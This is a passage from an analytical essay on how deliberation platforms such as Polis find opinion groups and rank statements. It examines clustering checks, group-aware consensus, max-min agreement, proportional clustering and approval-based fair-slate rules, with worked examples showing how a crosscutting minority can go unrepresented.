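Gelauff does not claim that either count is right. Both come from procedures that start at two groups, and nobody has checked either against independent evidence about the participants. Where the counts differ, the recomputed one is usually higher. This may be because Polis allows only two groups while a conversation is very small, and after that changes the number of groups only when a new number has scored best four times in a row. Gelauff didn't test this explanation.

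Even where the counts match, the groups may have different members. Gelauff could not recover the reported groups from the exported files, so a participant can't find out from the published data why Polis put them in group A.

### Are the groups only a summary?

The Computational Democracy Project, which develops Polis, has a reasonable reply to much of this. It accepts that there is no single right way to find opinion groups, and describes them as a lower-dimensional representation of a conversation, which lets people think about a handful of groups instead of thousands of participants and statements. Such a summary can be useful even if there are no gaps between the groups, just as schools can divide exam marks into grades without assuming that there are five types of pupil.

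But this defence also limits what a convener can conclude from the groups. The convener can say they divided participants into two groups to summarise their votes, but not that the public is split into two camps, because clustering the votes doesn't test whether that is true.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* defines opinion groups broadly enough to include ones that don't come from an algorithm. A convener could define them by people's responses to a few hand-picked statements. In the example population, grouping people by their answers on the third issue would bring all 20 members of the minority together. The convener would have to suspect beforehand that the issue mattered, but readers could see exactly what put someone in a group.

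Organisers can also openly create groups for a practical purpose, without assuming that the groups are natural camps. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, Yang and Bachmann (2025) describe a citizens' committee in the Swiss city of Winterthur that needed six discussion groups of six or seven people. They placed members on a two-dimensional map of their votes and cut it into "pizza slices" with about the same number of people in each. The slices were easy to explain and avoided the uneven groups that k-means often creates.

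K-means can also be used to measure polarisation. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) divided every national survey sample into exactly two groups, then measured the distance between the groups, the spread within them and how equal they were in size. In the United States, polarisation rose between 1988 and 2024, mainly because the groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. The polarisation scores were almost the same whether or not the researchers reduced the answers to two or three dimensions before clustering.

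That is good evidence that compression matters little for this measure of a whole society. It doesn't show that the same people end up in each group, or that a small minority remains visible. Young and colleagues say k-means identifies "coherent groups" of like-minded citizens, but a method that always makes two groups can't establish that. Even a population whose views follow a bell curve would get a positive distance score, so changes in the score are more informative than the fact that it is above zero.

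### What happens when people see the camps?

There are reasons to worry about showing people artificial camps. Dinkelberg, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2021), in *Detect opinion-based groups and reveal polarisation in survey data*, cite earlier research in which clusters of opinions became signs of group identity. Young and colleagues cite research on "false polarization", the finding that people consistently overestimate how far apart political groups are on the issues. A map that outlines two halves of a continuous population could add to that overestimate.

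There is little evidence that this happens on Polis. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which some participants see the opinion groups and others don't. The closest study is a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, which Gelauff describes. Venkat showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of a discussion, and people felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method, which builds on voting theory, than by the one from Polis. The trial compared whole summaries, so it can't isolate the effect of people seeing themselves assigned to a camp.

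The Winterthur committee provides little evidence on this point. Its members first talked with people who had voted similarly and then joined mixed groups. Yang and Bachmann note that discussion among like-minded people can polarise them, and that carefully integrating such discussion into a wider process can reduce this risk. But only 35 people attended the workshop, and there was no second committee without the groups for comparison.

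Grossi concludes that predicting how these algorithms behave with real participants requires methods from the social sciences. Polis already has the settings for a simple test. A convener could randomly assign people to two conversations that start with the same statements, show the opinion groups in only one, and then compare later votes and people's estimates of how divided everyone is.

### Checking reported groups

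Conveners can't settle the matter with one number, but several checks are easy to run once voting has closed.

The most informative check is to run the same procedure on artificial data that resembles the real data but has no groups. DataScience+'s *Your clusters are stable. That doesn’t mean they are real* applies this check to expert ratings of 1,310 coffees on six qualities and to body measurements of penguins from three species. For each dataset, the author generated 20 structureless copies with the same size and correlations. The resampling score in the table measures how much the original groups overlap with the groups found by clustering a new sample drawn from the data.

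| Data, with K = 3 | Silhouette | Silhouette in structureless copies | Resampling score | Resampling score in structureless copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.303 | 0.263–0.295 | 0.963 | 0.911–0.977 |
| Penguins | 0.447 | 0.254–0.286 | 0.965 | 0.820–0.956 |

Both silhouette scores are weak by common rules of thumb. However, the penguins' score is clearly higher than those of the copies, while the coffees' score is barely higher. The three groups of coffee correspond to low, medium and high quality, since they rank in the same order on all six ratings.

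For Polis, the artificial vote table should also have the same empty cells as the real one, because filling those cells with averages could by itself create or blur groups.

*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews a popular method that chooses the number of groups, K, whose results change least when the data are resampled. Poor stability is a good reason to distrust a set of groups, but high stability is only weak evidence that the groups exist. K-means splits a long, smooth cloud of points in nearly the same place each time, even though the cloud has no separate groups. It can also be stable when K is too small. In an example from *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), two of three real groups lie close together, and K-means with K = 2 always merges them.

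The same caution applies to Gelauff's finding that restarting the calculation gave identical groupings in 97.8% of cases. This rules out random starting points as an important source of error, but a single continuous population could also produce consistent groupings.

Some clustering algorithms can report a single group. *Clustering without clusters* (von Wegner and Hermann, 2026) studied four mathematical systems whose states each form one connected shape. It ran k-means and chose the number of groups with a rule that combines seven measures of cluster quality. The rule recommended between four and eight groups. It cannot recommend fewer than four, so, like Polis, it excludes the correct answer of one. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, found one group in every system. It also found one group in recordings of brain activity, which researchers usually divide into several types.

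Agreement between algorithms is weaker evidence of real camps if all of them have to divide the data. Dinkelberg and colleagues used three algorithms on a 2016 US election survey and got consistent results. In one analysis, they linked people who gave nearly the same answers to eight questions, then removed the links that connected otherwise separate parts of the network. The first cut separated only 41 people from the other 2,673. They cut the larger part again and got one group of 1,818, mostly Democrats, and another of 855, mostly Republicans.

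The second cut removed just 190 links from a network that began with about 50,000, which suggests a real boundary. But the network left out 367 of the 3,081 people who had answered all eight questions, because their answers didn't connect them to the rest. If many of them held unusual combinations of views, leaving them out made the parties look more separate than they were.

A simpler alternative is to test whether the distribution of positions along an axis has more than one peak. In the DataScience+ example, such a test found strong evidence of several peaks for the penguins and no such evidence for the coffees. It used only the first axis, so an analyst should repeat it on others. On X, active raters form two peaks on the first axis, which supports describing two sides there, but the spread on the second axis is continuous and doesn't support that description.

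All these checks can confirm the four groups in the example population and still miss the minority. To find it, an analyst can calculate how far each person's full set of votes is from their group's average.

| Groups | Squared distance, majority on the third issue | Squared distance, minority on the third issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.32 | 8.12 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 5.12 |

The 20 members of the minority are the furthest from their group's average with either number of groups. The distances have to be calculated from the votes, because on the map with four groups everyone is exactly at their group's average and all distances are 0. In a real conversation, an analyst should also compare only people who answered similar numbers of statements, since people who answer more have more chances to differ.

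### Fair and proportional clustering

Reporting these distances shows who fits badly, but doesn't give them a better group. Chen, Fain and colleagues addressed that problem in *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019). They give each group a centre, a point that represents its members. With n people and k centres, any n/k people are enough to claim a centre. A clustering is proportional if no set of at least n/k people would all be closer to the same unused centre than to their own nearest current centre.

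Suppose twelve residents stand on a line, five at 0, five at 2, one at 10 and one at 20. With K = 3, k-means puts its centres at 1, 10 and 20. Each of the two isolated residents gets a centre, while the other ten share one that matches nobody's view. This isn't proportional, because with three centres for twelve residents, four people are enough to claim one, and the five at 0 would all prefer a centre at 0.

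The standard algorithm, Greedy Capture, starts with a radius of 0 around every possible centre and slowly increases it. Whenever a circle contains at least n/k people who don't yet have a centre, the algorithm opens that centre and assigns them to it. As the radius grows, open centres also take in anyone they reach. In the example, the algorithm immediately opens centres at 0 and 2. The other two residents are too few to open their own, so the centre at 2 eventually takes them in. A convener could still place the spare third centre between those two residents, at 15, which would raise the k-means total from 10 to 50.

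The loss can be much larger. Chen and colleagues show that for some populations, every proportional clustering is arbitrarily bad by the k-means measure.

Perfect proportionality isn't always possible, but *Proportional Fairness in Clustering* (Kellerhals and Peters, 2023) shows that any clustering with a property adapted from committee elections comes close. The property requires that whenever n/k people are all within a given distance of the same possible centre, at least one of them is within that distance of a chosen centre. No group of n/k people can then find an unused centre that would cut every member's distance by a factor of more than 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Greedy Capture always produces a clustering with this property.

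The factor of 1 + √2 comes from comparing two people's gains. Suppose n/k people want a new centre, and Anna, the furthest from it, is at distance y. By the property, someone in the group, Ben, already has a centre within y. If Ben is at distance x from the proposed centre, switching improves his distance by a factor of at most y/x. Anna's distance to Ben's centre is at most y + x + y, the length of a route through the proposed centre and Ben, so switching improves hers by a factor of at most 2 + x/y. Increasing x/y raises Anna's limit but lowers Ben's. The limits are equal when x/y = √2 − 1, where both are 1 + √2, so at least one of them can't improve by more than that factor.

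The same property also protects individuals when every participant is a possible centre. Each person's nearest centre is no further away than twice the radius of the smallest circle around them that contains n/k people. Kellerhals and Peters prove a weaker guarantee, a factor of 3 instead of 2.41, for the case where the algorithm chooses centres only from among the participants but dissatisfied groups may propose any point. Using participants as centres would help Polis because each group would have a real person's votes at its centre instead of an average that perhaps nobody holds.

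These guarantees cover representation, not whether camps exist. For the bell-shaped town with k = 2, Greedy Capture opens only one centre, in the middle, which happens to be a sensible description. But it would also open only one in a town with two completely separate camps of 55 and 45 people, because opening a centre takes 50 people and the smaller camp has too few.

They do not help the crosscutting minority in the example population either. With k = 5, its 20 members are just enough to claim a centre. Suppose four of the centres match the majority members of the four combinations. Each minority member then differs from the nearest centre only on the two statements about the third issue, a distance of √8, or 2.83. A single centre for the whole minority would have to lie between its members on the other nine statements, and at least one of them would always be 3 or more away. Because no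 such centre would be closer for all 20, the clustering is perfectly proportional, even though none of those four centres matches the minority's view on the third issue.

If all 20 came from the same combination, they would share all eleven answers, and Greedy Capture would immediately give them their own centre.

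## Does requiring agreement across groups protect minorities?

Polis's group-aware consensus score multiplies the agreement rates of all the opinion groups, so opposition from one group can keep a statement off the list of common ground. This protects a minority whose members have a group of their own. If the clustering spreads them over several groups, their opposition lowers the score much less.

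### Blocking a statement

Suppose someone in the example population adds a statement expressing the majority's view on the third issue. The 80 people in the majority agree with it and the 20 in the minority disagree. The table shows the statement's score under three groupings of the same 100 people.

| Where the 20 opponents are | Agreement among all 100 | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
| In a group of their own, with the other 80 in a second group | 80% | 0.04 |
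| 10 in each of two groups of 50 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 5 in each of four groups of 25 | 80% | 0.37 |

The last row shows the groups that Polis would choose. Two whole groups reject each statement on the first two issues, so those statements score only 0.001 and the new statement would top the list of common ground. A reader would see that every group supports it, but not that the same 20 people might also disagree with the majority on related statements.

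The minority's own two statements do no better. In each group, 5 of 25 people agree with them, an estimated rate of 0.22, and multiplying the four groups' rates gives 0.002. The two statements are also missing from the lists of statements that distinguish each group. Their representativeness ratio is 1.07 in every group, compared with about 2.9 for statements on the larger issues. The ratio is above 1 only because of the counts that Polis adds to small numbers, since the actual agreement rate is 20% both inside and outside each group.

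If the 20 had a group of their own, the ratio would be 78, and their two statements would top that group's list. The statements still wouldn't count as common ground, with a score of 0.01. A minority with its own group can therefore block other people's statements and have its own views reported, but it can't make the others agree with those views.

### How the boundaries decide the ranking

The boundaries between groups can also change which of two statements ranks higher. Suppose a conversation has four groups of equal size, and the software merges them in pairs to make two. The table leaves out the small added counts, which hardly matter in large groups.

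| Agreement in the four groups | Product, four groups | Product, two merged groups | Lowest rate, four groups | Lowest rate, two merged groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 30% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With four groups, the statement with 75% support in every group narrowly beats the one that most of the fourth group rejects. Merging the fourth group with another reverses the order, although nobody has changed a vote. The merged group's 65% support for the second statement is an average of 100% and 30%, which hides the fourth group's opposition.

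The product doesn't always protect the fourth group, even when the software recognises it. The statement with 30% support in that group and unanimous support in the other three scores higher than the one with 70% support in all four.

Splitting a group also changes the scores. Suppose one statement has 90% support in the first of two camps and 50% in the second, while another has 50% in the first and 90% in the second. Multiplying the agreement rates gives both statements a score of 0.45. If k-means splits the first camp into two groups with the same opinions, the scores become 0.41 and 0.23, because the first camp's agreement rate now counts twice.

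These changes matter in practice because when Gelauff recomputed the number of groups, it often differed from the reported number. Scores also aren't comparable between conversations with different numbers of groups. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but 0.33 with five.

### Other ways to combine the groups

An alternative, max-min agreement, ranks statements by their agreement rate in the group that likes them least. In the table above, the statement that the fourth group rejects comes last whether or not the groups merge. Splitting a camp into groups with identical opinions doesn't change the ranking either. But group boundaries still matter. A statement with 60% support in every group would rank above the one with 30% support in the fourth group before the merger, but below it afterwards, when their lowest agreement rates would be 60% and 65%.

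*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) presents a formula that covers both max-min agreement and an ordinary majority count. It averages the groups' agreement rates, giving each group this weight:

weight of group j = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

Here aⱼ is group j's agreement rate, sⱼ is its size and b is the lowest agreement rate in any group. A higher α gives more weight to the groups that like the statement least, and a lower β reduces the advantage of large groups. Suppose 80% of a group of 900 people support a statement, but only 20% of a group of 100 do.

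| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 1 (overall agreement) | 0.74 |
| α = 0, β = ½ (large groups count for less) | 0.65 |
| α = 5, β = 0 (mostly the lowest rate) | 0.23 |
| α very large, β = 0 (max-min agreement) | 0.20 |

With this formula, a convener has to state openly how much power a small group should have. But the formula doesn't determine what counts as a group, since groups can come from demographics, clustering or positions on an axis like the one in Community Notes.

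A third kind of score also rewards shared rejection. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, describe a version for two groups with agreement rates p and q:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Ignoring passes, this score is the chance that one random person from each group gives the same answer. If the example population is split into two groups by the first issue, the minority's statements on the third issue score 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Statements on the second issue score 0.5, and those on the first score 0. The third issue now ranks highest, but as a point of agreement between the groups. A reader learns that most people in both groups reject the minority's view, but learns nothing about the people who hold it.

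Dong and colleagues found that the lowest rate closely tracked both the product and this third score in four real Polis conversations, each with two main groups. So the choice of formula may matter less than who is in each group, at least when there are only two.

### Groups chosen by the organisers

Organisers can choose the groups beforehand instead of learning them from votes. Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues did this in a project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part on Remesh, an online platform where people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers.

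The organisers divided participants into Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They decided against using only two groups, Israelis and Palestinians, because that risked marginalising Palestinian citizens of Israel, who may not fully identify with either side. Each group held its own dialogue before all three met in a joint one. The organisers expected unequal turnout and didn't want to turn anyone away, so they used max-min agreement, which gives each group the same power however many of its members attend.

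Nobody could vote on every answer, so software predicted the missing votes. The organisers then shortlisted answers whose agreement rate passed a threshold in every group. They saw a risk in applying this rule to many groups, such as those defined by age, gender and religiosity, because one wrong prediction could exclude a good answer.

Small samples create a similar risk even without predictions. Suppose 80% of people in every group support a statement, and the organisers ask ten people from each. The chance that support is 50% or less in at least one group's sample is about 10% with three separate groups and 33% with twelve. Protecting more groups therefore leads to more statements being rejected by accident. To reduce this risk, Konya and colleagues added a second shortlist made with the Community Notes model.

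A language model condensed the shortlisted answers into a few clear statements. Native speakers and representatives of all sides reviewed the statements, and participants then voted on them, with no predicted votes. Five demands to world leaders had at least 90% agreement on every side, and five messages to people in the region had at least 84%.

Participants also ranked the statements, because agreement alone doesn't show which ones matter most to them. A statement earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on, and the organisers averaged the results so that each side counted equally. The demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages scored 0.88 out of 1 and the next demand scored 0.33, although their lowest agreement rates were almost the same, at 92% and 93%.

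This is good evidence that the method can produce joint statements during a war, when many people involved doubted that constructive dialogue was possible. The participants were self-selected peacebuilders, so it isn't evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the ranking method contributed. To limit the risk of misuse, Konya and colleagues published no separate figures for each side. Readers can't check whether the same people dissented from several statements, which they would need to know to find a crosscutting minority.

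### Chosen or learned groups?

Groups chosen in advance protect identities that people already know are important. Each group keeps its power to block regardless of voting patterns, and no recalculation can merge it with another. Participants also know which groups count and can object before voting starts.

Learned groups can reveal divisions that nobody planned for. If the facilitators of the Uber consultation had measured consensus across taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, averaging the passengers' votes could have hidden their disagreement about Uber. Polis instead grouped people by their votes, so passengers who disagreed about Uber could end up in different groups.

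Choosing the groups in advance seems better for a conflict with known sides and a history of mistrust, because a side would have little reason to accept a result if an algorithm could remove its veto. Groups learned by clustering are more useful for an open consultation on a new topic, provided the convener checks whether the ranking stays much the same with a different number of groups.

Neither option protects a minority whose members are spread across the groups. If a few peacebuilders on each of the three sides opposed an international fund for the same reason, they would be a small minority in every group, like the 20 in the example population. Adding more traits helps only if the minority shares one, and it soon makes the groups tiny. Dividing 120 people by three sides, two genders and three age ranges gives 18 groups averaging fewer than seven people. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea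 of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving any coalition blocking power in proportion to its size, whether or not anyone has identified it beforehand.

### Does bridging favour bland or ambiguous statements?

Konya and colleagues warn that bridging may favour "anodyne" statements, because people on different sides agree more easily on something abstract than on a concrete proposal. One of their ten statements, that everyone must condemn violence and promote human dignity, had at least 93% agreement on every side. The lowest figure was 84%, for the call to end the occupation and settlement expansion. This fits their warning, but 84% is still high for such a contentious demand, and the proposal for an international fund had 93%. All ten statements had already passed the selection, so we can't tell from them how many concrete proposals were removed.

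Statements that most people accept are not hard to find on Polis. Gelauff found that 84% of participants' approved statements with at least seven votes had majority agreement, compared with 70% of conveners' opening statements. Some of this agreement is concrete. For example, both groups in the Uber consultation wanted to require liability insurance. But a convener still has to pick out the statements that would change something.

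A related objection is that ambiguous statements do well because each side can interpret them in its own way. Dong and colleagues tested this idea. They measured a statement's ambiguity by how much raters disagree about what it permits in specific cases. If x is the average judgment on a case, from 0 for "prohibited" to 1 for "permitted", the disagreement is

4x(1 − x)

Disagreement on a case is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the judgments are evenly split. If 27 of 30 raters say a statement permits something and the other three say the statement prohibits it, the disagreement is 0.36. The statement's ambiguity is its average disagreement over all the cases. One language model wrote 40 to 60 cases per conversation and invented 30 people with different interests, and another gave the judgments those people might give.

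Dong and colleagues applied the measure to the Uber consultation and to three conversations about climate policy from Austria's 2022 citizens' assembly. They compared each statement's ambiguity with its bridging, measured as the agreement rate in the less favourable of the two opinion groups, using the 413 statements that received responses from at least a fifth of each group. Ambiguity had no significant linear relationship with bridging in any of the four conversations, and they found no stable positive relationship when they varied the minimum response rate. In the conversation about energy, more ambiguous statements tended to have less support across groups, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 for minimum response rates of 10% to 40%.

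Data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for small groups to agree on, suggest a reason. In groups that began with people on both sides of a question, more ambiguous drafts got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more "slightly agree" and neutral ones. The share of people who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity seems to have weakened supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

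These results are evidence against the idea that ambiguous statements can easily get high bridging scores, but they don't rule it out. The simulated ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 in a test on 20 university speech policies, and nobody checked them against human ratings for the Polis statements. A noisy measure makes a real relationship harder to detect. The raters also judged machine translations, which may have been clearer or vaguer than the originals.

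The study doesn't settle the question of blandness, because a clear statement can still change nothing, like a proposal to keep a law that nobody wants to repeal. Konya and colleagues suggest measuring how concrete statements are and combining that measure with the bridging score.

### Finding common ground and representing everyone

Bridging aims to help people who usually disagree understand, trust and work with one another. The Alliance for Middle East Peace wanted demands it could present to governments on behalf of peacebuilders from every side. A demand with 99% support on one side and 40% on another would not have served that purpose, however high its total support. Leaving out a view that 20% of people hold is not a failure if the aim is to find common ground.

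A list of common ground can mislead readers who treat it as a summary of what everyone thinks. Small and colleagues say that their score respects minority dissent, which is true when the dissent is concentrated in an opinion group. Polis also lists what distinguishes each group, but the minority in the example population is missing from both kinds of list. *Computing Consensus* (2026), an anthropological study of Polis, argues that technologists who promise to save democracy with AI are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Putting agreement across groups at the top of a report reflects one such idea, and a convener who wants to know about neglected needs may reasonably prefer another.

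Participants seem to notice the difference. In Venkat's trial, they felt better represented by the social-choice summary than by Polis's. However, the social-choice method still needs theoretical work to adapt it fully to real-world use, according to the thesis that reports the trial, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations*.

One reason is probably that bridging scores each statement separately, so the top statements can all appeal to the same people. If someone added two statements of the majority's view on the third issue to the example, both would score 0.37 and take the first two places, even though the 20 members of the minority would agree with neither.

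Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, measured this effect with data from Remesh, where 105 to 307 Americans answered each of six questions about protests. They used different rules to select short lists of answers, then counted the people who approved of nothing on each list. Their bridging rule scored each answer by its lowest approval rate among groups defined by self-reported political leaning.

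On the two most controversial questions, choosing the answers with the most approvals was about as likely as choosing at random, or more likely, to leave people with no answer they approved of. Bridging left fewer people without one, but rules designed to represent as many people as possible usually did better still, especially on lists of two or three answers. Hafid and colleagues had to rely on predicted votes for much of this data, but they found the same pattern in a British dataset with complete votes. Bridging did best at finding a single answer that every political group supported, which is the task it was designed for.

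## Can statements be chosen fairly without drawing groups?

Choosing a short list of statements is much like electing a committee. The statements are the candidates, agreeing with a statement counts as voting for it, and the list, called a slate, is the committee. Researchers in social choice, the mathematical study of voting, have developed several definitions of a fair committee, none of which requires sorting the voters into groups first.

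### Electing a slate

The simplest rule picks the k statements with the most agreement. *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, by Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, shows that this rule can leave almost half the participants with no statement they support. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another, the most popular statements all come from the first set.

Justified representation rules this out. With n voters and a slate of k statements, it requires that in every group of n/k voters who all approve the same statement, at least one member approves something on the slate. With 100 people and a slate of five, 20 people are enough, so the 49 qualify and a slate without any of their statements fails.

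A single statement would satisfy that claim, but that is not much for nearly half the population. Extended justified representation guarantees more to larger groups. If at least ℓ × n/k people all approve the same ℓ statements, at least one of those people must approve at least ℓ statements on the slate. Both sides in the example have more than 40 members, so each side must have someone who approves at least two.

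Proportional approval voting is a rule for finding such a slate. The first statement on the slate that a person approves counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. The rule picks the slate with the highest total:

score = Σ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j)

Here j is the number of statements on the slate that a person approves, and the sum runs over everyone. The table applies the formula to the 51 and the 49.

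| Statements from the larger side | Statements from the smaller side | Total approvals | Proportional approval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 255 | 116 |
| 4 | 1 | 253 | 155 |
| 3 | 2 | 251 | 167 |
| 2 | 3 | 249 | 166 |

Counting approvals favours the first slate by a tiny margin, while proportional approval voting chooses three statements from one side and two from the other. Proportional approval voting always satisfies extended justified representation. No fast method is known for finding the highest-scoring slate, but a program can start with any slate and keep swapping statements as long as each swap raises the score by enough. The resulting slate also satisfies extended justified representation.

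Grossi contrasts this score with coverage, the number of people who approve at least one statement on the slate. Coverage is 51 for the first slate in the table and 100 for the other three, so a four-to-one split scores the same as a three-to-two split.

### Fairness without labels

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that justified representation doesn't require a platform to guess anyone's gender, ethnicity or politics. The groups with a claim to representation depend only on who approves which statements, so they differ between a debate about New York's budget and one about a basketball game.

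They combine the rule with bridging or other scores by choosing the highest-scoring slate that satisfies justified representation. Suppose a website highlights three comments for six users, split evenly into two camps. The comments with the best bridging scores might all appeal to the same two people, one from each camp. The other two people in each camp agree on a comment of their own, and two of the six users are enough to claim one of the three places. The combined rule therefore has to include, for each of these pairs, a comment that at least one of its members supports.

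Following the rule need not reduce the quality of the selected comments much. If opinions fall into a few groups whose members agree on something, one comment per group satisfies the rule, and the remaining places can go to the highest-scoring comments. In a test on comments about campus protests, Revel and colleagues found that adding the rule significantly improved representation without reducing the other measures of quality.

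The rule is weak, because a group of 20 counts as represented if just one member approves one statement. A slate could satisfy it even if most people approve none of its statements. Revel and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that earlier research found that common algorithms did not produce such extreme results. In their own test, more people approved of at least one selected statement when the rule was applied.

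### Deciding whom to ask about what

All these definitions assume that we know which statements each person approves. But Halpern and colleagues report that participants in the Uber consultation voted on an average of only 10.57 of 197 statements. They therefore studied how a platform should choose which statements to show each person.

One option is to choose the questions before anyone votes, which prevents early voters from influencing what later ones see. But this can require an impractical number of people. Suppose half the participants agree only with statement A, while the other half agree with both B and C. A fair slate of two must include A. All three statements have 50% support, so the platform can't tell which one is A until it asks the same people about at least two of them. If the three are among 128 statements, there are 8,128 possible pairs, and only three would help.

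For larger slates, the platform may have to ask people about exactly the right combination of many more statements. Halpern and colleagues prove that for some slate sizes, the number of people needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the statements requires 2,048 times as many people.

Their alternative is adaptive, which means that it uses earlier votes to choose later questions:

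1. Start with any slate of k statements.
2. Show new participants the whole slate together with some other statements.
3. Use their votes to estimate how much each of the other statements would add to the proportional approval score.
4. Add the best one, and remove the statement whose loss costs least.
5. Repeat until no other statement would add enough to justify a swap.

Showing people the whole slate is essential because a new statement is worth more if its supporters approve nothing else on the slate. The number of people needed now grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

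However, guaranteeing success still takes an enormous number of people. For a slate of five from 128 statements, with 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives almost 3 billion. If a group has to be twice as large to make the same claim, the number falls to about 8.5 million. These figures cover the worst possible pattern of opinions, so the method's value depends on how it performs on more ordinary ones.

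### Tests on Polis conversations

Halpern and colleagues tested a version that reuses old votes and shows promising statements more often. They used 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters and 31 to 1,719 statements. For each dataset, they chose slates of 5, 7 and 10 statements, which made 39 problems, and they ran each problem ten times. Each simulated participant voted on 20 statements.

They judged a slate by how much adding one more statement would raise the average person's score. If no statement would raise it by more than 1/k, the slate satisfies extended justified representation. In the example with the 51 and the 49, a slate of five statements from the larger side fails, because adding one of the other side's statements would raise the average by 0.49, above the limit of 0.2.

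Picking the most approved statements fell short of this benchmark in 38% of cases, even though that rule used everyone's votes on every statement. The adaptive method met it in 83% of cases with only 20 votes per person, and never missed it by much. A simpler adaptive version, which discarded old votes after each swap, often failed.

Some of the 38% of slates that missed the benchmark may still satisfy extended justified representation, because meeting the benchmark is sufficient for the rule but not necessary. Halpern and colleagues describe simple approval counts as performing surprisingly well in most experiments. They tested only slates of contested statements, removing every statement that more than 60% of people approved, because a few near-universal statements make the fairness rules trivial to satisfy.

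Another limitation, which matters more for crosscutting minorities, is that most of the real votes were missing. Halpern and colleagues filled the gaps with matrix factorization, which predicts votes from a few shared patterns. These predictions can miss a view that is unrelated to people's other opinions, so the completed data may contain fewer crosscutting minorities than the real conversations did. A live platform would avoid this by asking people for their votes instead of predicting them.

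A second test combined votes from two Reddit forums, one of them conservative, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments. When the slate was the ten most approved comments, about a quarter of voters approved at most one of them. With proportional approval voting and complete votes, that share was under 10%, and the adaptive method came close to this.

To use the method, Polis would have to give it at least partial control over which statements people see. The guarantee would not cover late statements unless enough people voted on them, which is another reason to stop accepting new statements early. Grossi notes that almost all work on representative slates has been academic, so there is little experience with them in real consultations.

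### A fair slate can still omit the minority's issue

In the example population, a slate of three statements on the first issue and two on the second satisfies justified representation. The minority on the third issue has 20 members, just enough to claim a place on a slate of five. But the rule requires only one of them to agree with a statement on the slate, and 15 do because of their views on the other two issues.

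The same slate also satisfies extended justified representation and passes the benchmark from the Polis tests, since another statement would add at most 0.125 to the average score. The slate would still satisfy justified representation if we replaced one of the first-issue statements with one that opposes the minority's view.

Proportional approval voting gives more representation to the third issue, but only later in the selection. The table shows the result of adding statements one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total score most.

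| Place on the slate | Most that a statement on the larger issues would add | What a third-issue statement would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The third issue first appears in ninth place, after five statements on the first issue and all three on the second. It adds 7.6 points, of which 5 come from the five minority members who disagree with the statements on both larger issues and so agree with nothing else on the slate, and 2.6 come from the other 15.

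The minority's place therefore depends on what else its members believe.

| Where the 20 minority members are | First third-issue statement appears |
|---|---|
| 5 in each of the four combinations | 9th |
| All agree on both larger issues | 10th |
| All disagree on both larger issues | 4th |

Clustering makes a minority easier to see if it is concentrated in any one combination. When statements are chosen without groups, concentration helps only if the members have little else on the slate to approve. If all 20 disagree on both larger issues, justified representation also guarantees them a statement on a slate of five.

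Coverage brings in the third issue much earlier, in third place. One statement on each of the larger issues covers 75 people, and after that only a third-issue statement covers anyone new. But adding a single statement can undo this. If all 50 opponents on the first issue support the new statement, it and one of the original six together cover everyone, and coverage gives no further reason to include the third issue.

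The added statement would also help the 20 people who disagree with all eleven original statements. These rules count only agreement, so none of them can represent those people until someone writes a statement they support.

Justified representation and proportional approval voting protect voters, so an issue is protected only if its supporters have too little else they approve of on the slate. That makes sense for a committee whose members will decide many questions, since a voter can reasonably accept a representative who shares most of their views. It makes less sense for a list meant to show a town council what residents care about. If the list includes a statement about parking that 15 residents approve of, the council still doesn't know that the same residents want the library open on Sundays.

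A convener could sort the statements by topic and reserve places for each, but would then have to decide what counts as a topic and how many places it gets. Revel and colleagues note that work on recommender systems usually defines diversity by the content of the items, while their own approach looks at whom the items represent. A summary of a consultation probably needs to consider both the content of the statements and whom they represent.

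A fairness rule also leaves many slates to choose from, and the number depends on the votes. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters examined real and synthetic elections in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* and found substantial variation in how much such rules restrict the choice. A convener who reports only that a slate is "proportional" therefore hasn't explained how they chose it from the other proportional slates.

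### The proportional veto core

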